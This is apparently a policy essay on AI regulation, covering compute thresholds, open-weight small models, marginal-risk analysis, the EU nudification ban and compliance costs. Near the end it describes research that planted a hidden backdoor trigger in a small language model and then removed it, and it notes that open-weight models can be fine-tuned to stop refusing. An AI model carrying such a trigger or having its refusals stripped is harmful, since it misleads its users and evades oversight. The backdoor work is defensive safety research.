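Even in 2024, later training could add a lot of capability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Fine-tuning typically used about 1 percent of the original compute, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. With the best of those improvements, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. Even if fine-tuning added 14 percent, its total compute would be 5.7 × 10^24, well below the EU's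 threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler nonetheless advised against counting later training because they considered it too small and too awkward to measure, but the EU and the American states do count it.

Kaplan's article of December 2026 made the effect much easier to see. OpenAI had published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve and a list of objections. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets out some of the figures beside a capability index called the AECI:

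| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI scaled up pre-training, has a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o, as expected from the scaling laws. But o3 beats GPT-4.5 by 12 points with a higher loss, and beats GPT-4o by 22 points with almost the same loss. Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gap to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

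These figures are evidence against a limit based on pre-training alone. They are weaker evidence against the laws, because a model like o3 also used compute in reinforcement learning, and a total that includes it might put the models in a more sensible order. Nobody outside the companies can check this without published totals. Kaplan also objected that a cap on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. A compute threshold that ignored later training would create the same incentive.

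The change also shows up in the overall pace of progress. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without that kind of training have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024 and says it roughly coincided with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which doesn't show that they caused it.

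### More computing at run time

A trained model can also do better if it is given more compute for each question, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or to try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. At two operations per parameter for each token, an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^12 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as much, although its training compute is the same.

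Developers usually train a model to make good use of extra thinking time, so the effect of that time is hard to separate from the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists a GPQA Diamond score of 60 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called 3.6) and 79 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, although the two models had almost the same loss.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out early that governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere were writing laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time. He also cited growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall". That claim has held up less well, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves have continued to fall. But his legal point doesn't depend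 on it. If users can pay for more run-time reasoning to make a model more capable after release, the compute figure that the developer calculated before release can't establish how capable the model will be.

The cost of run-time computing is somewhat reassuring for regulators. A developer pays for training once, and anyone who obtains the weights gets the benefit for free, but someone who relies on run-time computing must pay again for every problem. This constrains a person with one graphics card much more than a criminal group or a government with a data centre.

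### Specialised models

General models are trained on many subjects. A model trained only on protein sequences, or mostly on computer code, can reach a high level in that one field with much less compute, so a threshold calibrated on general models will tend to miss it. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and would leave them partly to other laws. President Biden's order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models to try to address this problem within a compute rule. A compute threshold can also catch a narrow model it was not meant to cover, as in the European Commission's example of a chess-playing model.

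### Leading models below the American threshold

Until late 2026, the argument that leading models might fall below 10^26 FLOP of training compute was largely a forecast. McCandlish confirmed part of it on 4 December in a statement on X about the year's Claude models. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, says he credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says McCandlish later clarified that his figure includes training after pre-training. Uncounted reinforcement learning therefore can't explain the result.

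He gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which ones he meant or how far below the threshold they were. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. He also guessed that new methods in 2026 have cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, an equally capable model would now take about 10^26. Both numbers are one commenter's estimates, but they illustrate how little progress could bring such a model down to the American threshold.

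The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP need no transparency report under the American laws. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if any of its models crossed that threshold, while a company that made only models below it would not.

The disclosure also weakens, but doesn't overturn, the premise behind Transformer's argument. If a model can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, new abilities won't always appear first in the largest training runs. The most dangerous ones still might. McCandlish's phrase, "pushed the frontier of capabilities", could refer to an advance in one skill, and the models that Nesov expects to be above the threshold include Anthropic's most capable. Still, the disclosure shows that not every leading model needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

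The weakness extends beyond national laws. backslashN said the news was bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a group could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

### How far smaller models trail the frontier

Together, these effects determine how quickly small models catch up with the leading ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on a single gaming graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 62 on GPQA Diamond, against 60 for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released ten months before it.

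The models in that comparison have up to about 33 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 3 percent of the American threshold. So in 2025, a level of ability that had been the best in the world was appearing within about a year in models far below both thresholds.

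Test scores probably make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI warns that makers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. On LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, gpt-oss-20B still rated below the older Claude. *How far behind are open models?* looks at open-weight models of all sizes on 17 tests. They trailed by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones.

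More recent figures cover open-weight models in general, including very large ones, so they can't replace the single-card estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Few people could run the largest open-weight models at home, but any company with a rack of suitable chips could.

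A threshold on training compute can therefore still sort the models of one period into those more and less likely to be at the frontier. What it can't do for long is mark a level of ability, and a legislature that picked 10^26 because of what such models could do in 2023 would need to revisit the number every year or two. (Whether to lower it, raise it or measure something else is a separate argument.)

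### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would miss much of the risk. Two companies could train identical models that can find serious flaws in software. One might offer its model only to customers it has identified and watch for signs of attack, while the other publishes the weights. Both models would have the same training compute and test scores, but a criminal would find the second far easier to use.

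Risk also depends on who might attack and how well society can cope. Heim and Koessler's relevant factors include the number of malicious actors, what they are able and willing to do, and how well institutions can absorb attacks and failures. They also note that even without malice, a more capable model's mistakes can do more damage because more people use it and rely on it. But a mediocre model that thousands of clinics depend on might cause more harm than a far more capable one used only in a laboratory.

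Some harms need very little capability. Transformer defends compute thresholds but calls them poorly suited to non-consensual sexual images and racial bias, which were already problems with the models of 2024.

A model can also be more capable in some areas than in others. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag on the skills that matter for cyberattacks. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that measure, performed as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. Such a model adds less harm if software makers have used that time to find and repair their products' worst flaws with the closed models. If they haven't, an attacker can use the open model to exploit those flaws without needing an account with a company that might be monitoring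 its users.

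## What harm and what good can small open models do?

An open model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what criminals could already do with other tools, such as search engines, older software and other models. This risk can be low for a capable model and high for a modest one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it. The steps are for open models of every size, so they can help test the common claim that small ones are safe enough to leave unregulated.

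### Six steps for judging added harm

Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money, is a simple example. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out, with what resources and how. Here it might be a small gang that uses a free model to write its emails. The second step is to establish how much phishing happens without open models, and it was common long before chatbots. The third step is to list the existing defences, such as the filters in email services and operating systems.

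The analyst does not look for evidence of what open models add until the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues use phishing as an example of a concern that existing measures address well, since filters can catch a scam email whether a person or a machine wrote it. The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps by using similar models to detect fraud. In the sixth, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. For phishing, an important assumption is that filters can cope with emails a model has tailored to each victim, however many a gang can send. If they can't, open models add more harm than the analysis suggests.

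The same steps give a different answer for sexual images of real people made without their consent. The threat comes mostly from individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures. People have long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Platforms can take the images down, but that does little to stop people making them.

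Open image models made the problem considerably worse. People can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, users with no special skill can produce images with it. Many of the models run on a laptop or even a phone, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to stop them spreading. They thought it more promising to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to this purpose, and of the images themselves.

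Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The one on phishing, for instance, didn't cover existing defences or show that open models add to the risk. These gaps mean that the studies hadn't established how large the risks are, not that the risks are small. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the tools people already have.

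The answer also depends on which tools the analyst compares the model with. A small open model that is a year behind the best closed models adds nothing to what is technically possible. But criminals may not be able to use those closed models freely, because the companies that run them can block or report customers. For them, the fairer comparison is with other models anyone can download. Kapoor and colleagues accept either comparison, and warn against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work.

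Comparing a new model with open models already on the internet can miss harm that builds up, since each release may add very little to the one before while the total over several years is large. OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with other open and closed models before releasing them in 2025. Its researchers explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they gave added harm more weight than in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after releasing the weights.

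### Harms that need little capability

The strongest evidence that models far from the frontier do harm concerns sexual images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 image model variants made to depict identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, two of the largest model-sharing sites. These had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 variants they examined in detail, 96 percent depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

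Most of these variants are fine-tuned copies that someone could make on a consumer computer, so the extra training falls far below any compute threshold in current law. Many had descriptions suggesting they were for making sexual images, in breach of the sites' terms, but some had other uses. The download figures don't show how many people were harmed. Some downloaders may have made no images while others could have made thousands, and the figures exclude privately shared variants.

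The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, has seen a similar rise. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 8,029 criminal AI-made images and videos for 2025. IWF analysts recorded 3,443 AI-made videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. They think new open-source video models may have contributed to the increase, but the figures also depend on where they search and what the public reports. Some of this material comes from offenders who use powerful hardware and techniques that take months to learn.

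Fraud doesn't require a frontier model either, because less capable models can clone a voice or write a fluent email. But there is much less evidence that open models have made fraud worse.

Large companies' models cause some of these harms too. Euronews (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated millions of non-consensual sexual images of women and children. A law would have to cover both large models and small open ones to reach both Grok and the variants on Civitai. However, xAI can change Grok for all its users at once, which nobody can do with models that people have already downloaded.

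### The EU's ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. An EU ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the ban and is the Digital Omnibus that also extended lighter procedures to mid-sized firms.

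The ban applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to make such images. It also applies if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that doesn't require "significant technical modification" and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make the prohibited material. These rules apply regardless of parameter count, training compute or revenue, so a three-person app studio faces the same prohibition as xAI.

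The maximum fine for breaking this ban does depend on company size. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, it is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is whichever is lower. Mid-sized firms above the SME limit do not get this lower maximum. A studio with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay up to €140,000, and a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €700 million.

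A ban like this requires almost nothing of a harmless developer. The Swiss university group's model produces only text, so the group doesn't need an audit or paperwork to show that it complies. In this respect, the ban differs greatly from the audit law in the opening example, though both apply to models of every size.

Someone who publishes a small image model is in a harder position. Before release, the developer can remove sexual images from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. Afterwards, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies people already have. The regulation's preamble partly allows for this, because what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider distributes the system, with open-source release given as an example. The ban also applies to AI systems rather than models, so it is somewhat unclear whether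 it covers a developer who publishes only a file of weights.

If fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification, the authorities would have to pursue whoever published the variant, who may be anonymous, rather than the original developer. Someone who makes images at home for private use is even harder to reach, because the AI Act generally doesn't bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Criminal law may still apply to them, since the ban doesn't replace it.

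In June 2026, shortly before the ban on AI nudifiers began, a national communications regulator said the EU hadn't fully defined how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

### Harms that come from the setting

A modest model can also do serious harm when an institution relies on it for important decisions. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, Dinah van der Geest (2025) describes how the Dutch tax agency looked for benefits fraud with a fairly simple algorithm that used characteristics such as dual nationality and income. The algorithm wrongly flagged many people from minorities and low-income families. The agency unjustly demanded repayments, and the consequences included family separations and suicides. Van der Geest, who works for the human rights organisation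 ARTICLE 19, also imagines a government that screens asylum applications with a small language model. If the model is biased and no official checks its work properly, people could lose protection they are entitled to.

In cases like these, a larger model wouldn't necessarily be safer. The harm depends on the data, on what officials do with the result and on whether the people affected can challenge it. The same is true of the hiring tool built on the university's model, since nobody can tell from its compute whether it ranks older applicants unfairly.

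Van der Geest concludes that lawmakers shouldn't rely on compute as the main sign of risk, though she would keep it as one of several. Her examples are a strong argument against a law with only a compute threshold, but a weaker one against the EU's approach, which combines compute thresholds for models with separate rules for systems used in areas such as hiring.

The marginal-risk steps are harder to apply here, because the existing risk includes the mistakes and prejudices of human officials. A small model might be less prone to both. But it might also be so cheap that many more agencies automate decisions they used to leave to people, which would spread any fault in the model across far more cases. Settling this for a particular office would require comparing the model's decisions with those of its officials.

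The EU has made that comparison somewhat easier. The regulation now lets providers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk category process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It gives the example of biased scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can shut certain groups out of public services. It doesn't require providers or users to look for bias.

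### Narrow scientific models

Some researchers train models on biological sequences, such as those of proteins, instead of ordinary text. These models can help scientists develop medicines, but the concern is that someone could use the same biological knowledge to cause harm. They need far less compute than frontier language models, and President Biden's order set a much lower reporting threshold for them.

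The American frontier laws and the EU's model tiers cover only general-purpose models, so a model that handles only biological sequences probably falls outside all of these rules, however much compute its developers used.

The case for covering these models rests on harm they might make possible, and there is no record of harm comparable to the one for sexual images. Turning a design on a computer into a physical substance would also take materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so controls on those may offer better protection than a rule about the model. But a disaster could be so large that waiting for a record of harm would be reckless.

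With ordinary language models, the biological concern is instead that they might advise someone who lacks expertise. Kapoor and colleagues were fairly reassuring about this in 2024, noting that the models they considered mostly repeated what was already online and that two studies had found the models gave people little more help than an internet search.

Later results weaken that argument. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI ran in August 2025. The company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters,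 more than either Apertus model, so these results aren't evidence about the smallest models. A score on a written test also doesn't show what a person could do in a laboratory. But practical troubleshooting is harder to find online than published facts, so a 2024 comparison with internet search is no longer enough to support the argument.

### Why open weights cut both ways

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. A sharing site can delete its copy, but people who have the weights can pass them on directly. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

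Testing a model on the day of release can't show how much harm it will eventually do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek's R1 as an example. If users can get past a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer a model as a hosted service and publish the weights only after a sufficient time without substantial harm. This is easier for a company that already sells access than for a university, which would have to pay for the servers. Some dangers may also go unnoticed during the hosted period, since people can't remove the safeguards from a hosted model as freely as from a downloaded one.

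Many of the benefits come from the same lack of control. Companies regularly retire closed models, and outside researchers can then no longer repeat experiments that used them, but a published model remains available. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to the developer, because the developer cannot see how people use it. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic comments.

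Outsiders can also inspect the weights for problems that the developer missed. But to find out where a model's biases come from, they usually need the training data too, and most developers who publish their weights don't publish that.

### Who uses small open models, and for what

Download figures show how popular open models are, but not what people use them for, since artists, researchers and people making sexual deepfakes may all start from the same file. Hawkins and colleagues reported in 2025 that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.2 million models. The two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, together had 5 million downloads a month.

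The most detailed evidence of a benefit concerns safety research. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review experiments in which researchers corrected a small model's behaviour and transferred the correction to a larger one. In one case, a model of about half a billion parameters had a "back door", a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. The researchers found an adjustment to the model's internal activity that almost eliminated the problem. They then adapted the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the second from a different family. In those models, the trigger went from working almost every time to working less than 5 percent of the time. The computing cost less than $80.

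In a second set of experiments, adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work for the AI company Martian, expect such methods to carry over to frontier models. That is a large step up from 8 billion parameters, and a correction that works on a planted fault may not work on one that arose in ordinary training. Still, a university can run experiments like these for very little money, and it could not do so on a closed frontier model.

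Upadhyay and colleagues want governments to require frontier companies to publish a small version of each large model for this kind of research. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter version would cost about $93,000, including 5,700 hours of chip time for the main training. The estimate seems low for a model as good as Apertus. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would complete about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, around 1/35 of the compute used to train the small Apertus model. Distillation from the large model could make up some of the difference.

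In medicine and for less widely spoken languages, the argument for small open models is based more on what they make possible than on measured results. Confidentiality rules can make it hard for a clinic to send records to an outside company, but the clinic can avoid this by running a model on its own computer. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can fine-tune an open model on their own texts. The Swiss universities trained Apertus on more than 1,800 languages, with about 40 percent of the data in languages other than English, which at least gives such groups a starting point.

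None of this measures how many patients or speakers have benefited. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that the economic benefits of open models were largely undocumented, and that people may choose a model for its quality rather than its openness. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the benefits clear but finds it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Legislatures therefore don't have good figures for either the benefits or the added risk.

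### How long can small models stay low-risk?

The claim that small models are low-risk is most convincing for harms that need abilities near the frontier, such as finding serious flaws in well-tested software. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk there. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and defenders could use the same models to find the flaws first.

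That judgement is now old, but its stated assumptions can be checked. They were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in the models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Defenders with access to the best closed models still have an advantage, but open-weight models catch up on cyber skills within months.

Small models take longer to catch up with frontier models. If they continue at their 2025 pace, a dangerous ability that first appears in a frontier model could be available on a home computer about a year later. The ability to carry out cyberattacks could take somewhat longer.

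The protection that year gives depends on the defence. Software companies can use it to repair flaws, although some customers will never install the repairs. It gives no protection against sexual images, because people already have the models needed to make them. In biology, a year may be too short, since new medical treatments and better controls on dangerous materials can take much longer than a software update.

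## What does a uniform rule cost a small developer?

Suppose the yearly audit in the opening example costs $500,000. A developer with a budget of $2 million would spend 25 percent of it on the audit, while one with a budget of $10 billion would spend 0.005 percent. The small developer might have to lay off several researchers to pay for the audit.

In practice, compliance costs are rarely a single fixed sum, so how badly a uniform rule hurts small developers depends on how many of those costs are lower for smaller developers or smaller models.

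### Which costs shrink

Legal advice costs a small developer almost as much as a large one, because a lawyer has to read the same statute for both. Documentation costs a little less, and an audit has a minimum price however simple the model. Testing a simple model can cost much less, because a model that can't write working code doesn't need weeks of trials to see whether it can break into a bank's systems. The cost of protecting weights against theft also varies, and a developer that publishes its weights avoids it.

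The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put numbers on this for an early draft of the AI Act, which was stricter on model developers than the final law. The Future Society is a non-profit group that wanted strict rules for general-purpose models. Its estimates per model were:

| Cost | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and quality-management system | €360,000 | €360,000 |
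| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Extra in-house evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Compute rises 100-fold between the two columns and investment about 33-fold, but the compliance cost less than doubles. The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules starting at 10^24 FLOP.

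For the companies it had in mind, that seems right. But its investment figure includes €41 million in staff pay regardless of model size, an amount derived from half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. It also includes the price of buying chips, which a small developer would probably rent. Without the staff pay, the share for the smaller model rises from 1.34 percent to about 4.3 percent. The Future Society assumed that spending on hardware and energy scales with compute, so a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would need about €1.9 million for both. The flat €360,000 for paperwork, which excludes testing, would add 19 percent to that.

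No developer pays this cost for a model today, because the final Act requires a quality-management system only for high-risk AI systems. The figure gives some idea of what the draft would have cost if the EU had applied it to every model above 10^23 FLOP.

The total cost also depends on how often a duty applies. A company can reuse a quality-management system for later products, but if every model needs an audit, it pays again with each release. Someone who publishes a dozen fine-tuned variants a year would pay far more if a rule applied to each model rather than to each developer.

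### The theory of regulatory tiering

Economists call lighter requirements for smaller firms "regulatory tiering". In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modeled a tax on the harm firms do to others, which costs both the firms and the regulator money to collect. They showed that if compliance costs larger firms less per unit of output, a tiered rule can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, but only "under certain circumstances".

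A simplified calculation shows why the circumstances matter. Suppose a duty costs each firm a fixed sum F, plus v for each unit it produces, and prevents harm worth b per unit. For a firm that produces q units, the duty is worth its cost when

q × (b − v) > F, or q > F / (b − v)

Suppose an audit costs $500,000 regardless of the number of users and prevents $1 of harm per user. The audit is worth doing for any model with more than 500,000 users. For a model with 20,000 users, society would spend $500,000 to prevent $20,000 of harm, so an exemption makes sense.

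The answer changes if small developers' models do more harm per user. If the audit would prevent $50 of harm for each user of the small model, 10,000 users are enough to justify it, and the exemption is a mistake. Investigating the harm per user, rather than relying on the developer's size, could settle this for a particular kind of model.

An AI developer's output is also hard to define. Revenue doesn't work as a measure for a university that gives its model away, because it is zero however many people use the model. The number of users is a better measure, but nobody can count the users of a file that people copy freely.

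A rule can reduce a small developer's duties without removing them entirely. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest that a small developer might have to file certain reports without running the same evaluations as a large one. They also suggest lifting some requirements from a model that has not materially contributed to a given risk after months of use. Both would cut the fixed cost while still giving the regulator some information.

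Evidence from other industries mostly supports the view that identical requirements burden small businesses more relative to their size. Douglas and Land Pejoska found this in *Regulation and small business*, a review for the Australian Treasury, but also warned that tiering requirements by size can discourage firms from growing.

However, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* reports work by the economists Trebbi and Zhang on the share of labour costs that American firms devote to compliance. The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, then falls. At its peak, it is 40 to 50 percent higher than for the smallest firms. Existing exemptions may explain their low figure. If so, the pattern is little guide to what the smallest firms would pay under a uniform rule, but it suggests that medium-sized firms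 can be too large for the exemptions but too small to spread the cost.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law in force since May 2018, is probably the best-studied case of a nearly uniform rule on software. It applies to firms anywhere in the world that process the personal data of EU residents, with few concessions for small firms. Fines can reach 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

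*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent.

The law apparently kept out apps that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed. If they could, higher costs would mainly have stopped apps that nobody wanted, and losing those would have done little harm. Using an economic model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumer surplus,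 the value users get beyond what they pay, would end up 32 percent lower.

They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Of these, 85 percent listed administrative burdens as a challenge of compliance, 48 percent listed extra costs and 36 percent listed a lack of knowledge about the law's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. These figures may understate the effect, since the survey missed anyone who had already left the business.

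Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had by then started removing outdated apps and apps that broke its privacy rules from the Play Store, and had improved its automatic detection of copies. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop. The Oxford researchers were also surprised that a European law would have such a large effect when Europe accounted for less than 18 percent of Play Store revenue.

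This is a serious problem for the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. The evidence that it reduced the number of new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have been the cause. But the decline on both stores began before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, but a maturing market could have produced much the same decline, and since the GDPR covers both stores, neither provides a comparison without it.

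Studies of investment have a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. According to INFORMS, the paper's publisher, the data run from more than two years before the law's enactment to almost a year after it took effect. Both the number of deals and the amounts raised fell in the EU relative to elsewhere, most of all for newer ventures, data-related ones and those selling to consumers. DCI, the group behind one version of the analysis, reported in a PR Newswire release that the number of deals a month fell by 26.1 percent and the money raised per deal by 33.8 percent. It added that the long-run effect was unclear.

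A relative fall in EU venture investment may partly reflect money moving to American start-ups, so it doesn't measure the loss to the world. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that after May 2018 American investors did fewer deals in the EU and favoured ventures closer to home. Joint deals, often led by European investors, offset part of the decline.

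Garrett Johnson's review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, finds that the literature has "largely—though not universally" documented harm to firms. Johnson also names the lack of a suitable control group as one of the main difficulties in this research.

### What the AI Act costs

Estimates of the AI Act's cost are mostly forecasts, because its heaviest duties for AI systems don't start until December 2027, and they vary widely. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of compliance at between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. This was up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, and verification would add another 2 to 5 percent. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller, 2021) put the total at least 60 times higher. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech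 Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry American think tank.

Estimates for a single firm differ just as widely. The Commission expected each application to cost €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, according to a cost table printed with the European Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *European AI Act* compares the compliance figure with an average price of €170,000 for an AI system. Mueller estimated that a small business with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000. He reckoned this would take about 40 percent of the business's profits if it had a turnover of €10 million.

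Both sides drew on the same research, which the Commission ordered from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that the rules could add up to 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. CEPS explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) what it thought had gone wrong with the larger figures.

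The €31 billion seems to come from applying the 17 percent to all European spending on AI. Only high-risk systems have to meet the main requirements, and Renda and colleagues assumed that these were 10 percent of the total. That correction alone reduces the estimate to about €3 billion. The 17 percent is also for a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements, whereas most companies would check that their product is accurate even if no law required it.

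CEPS thought the €400,000 figure probably came from adding two of its own numbers, €330,000 to set up a quality-management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost was the top of a range that began at €193,000, and a firm that already has such a system wouldn't pay it.

The Commission's figures also omit some cost categories that were in the study it paid for, according to Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, which examined both the official estimates and Mueller's. The most important omission was the cost of a quality-management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that including this cost would be misleading because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system.

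That may be true of a medical-device manufacturer, but it is much less likely to be true of the 20-person company that fine-tunes the university's model into a hiring tool. By the study's numbers, such a company would pay between €264,000 and €401,000 to set up a system and maintain it for a year, so Mueller's figure is close to the top of a reasonable range for this kind of firm. The simplified quality-management rules for small firms should now lower the cost. Renda and colleagues warned that the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market, in a passage quoted by Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament. They also conceded that nobody knew the true share of high-risk systems.

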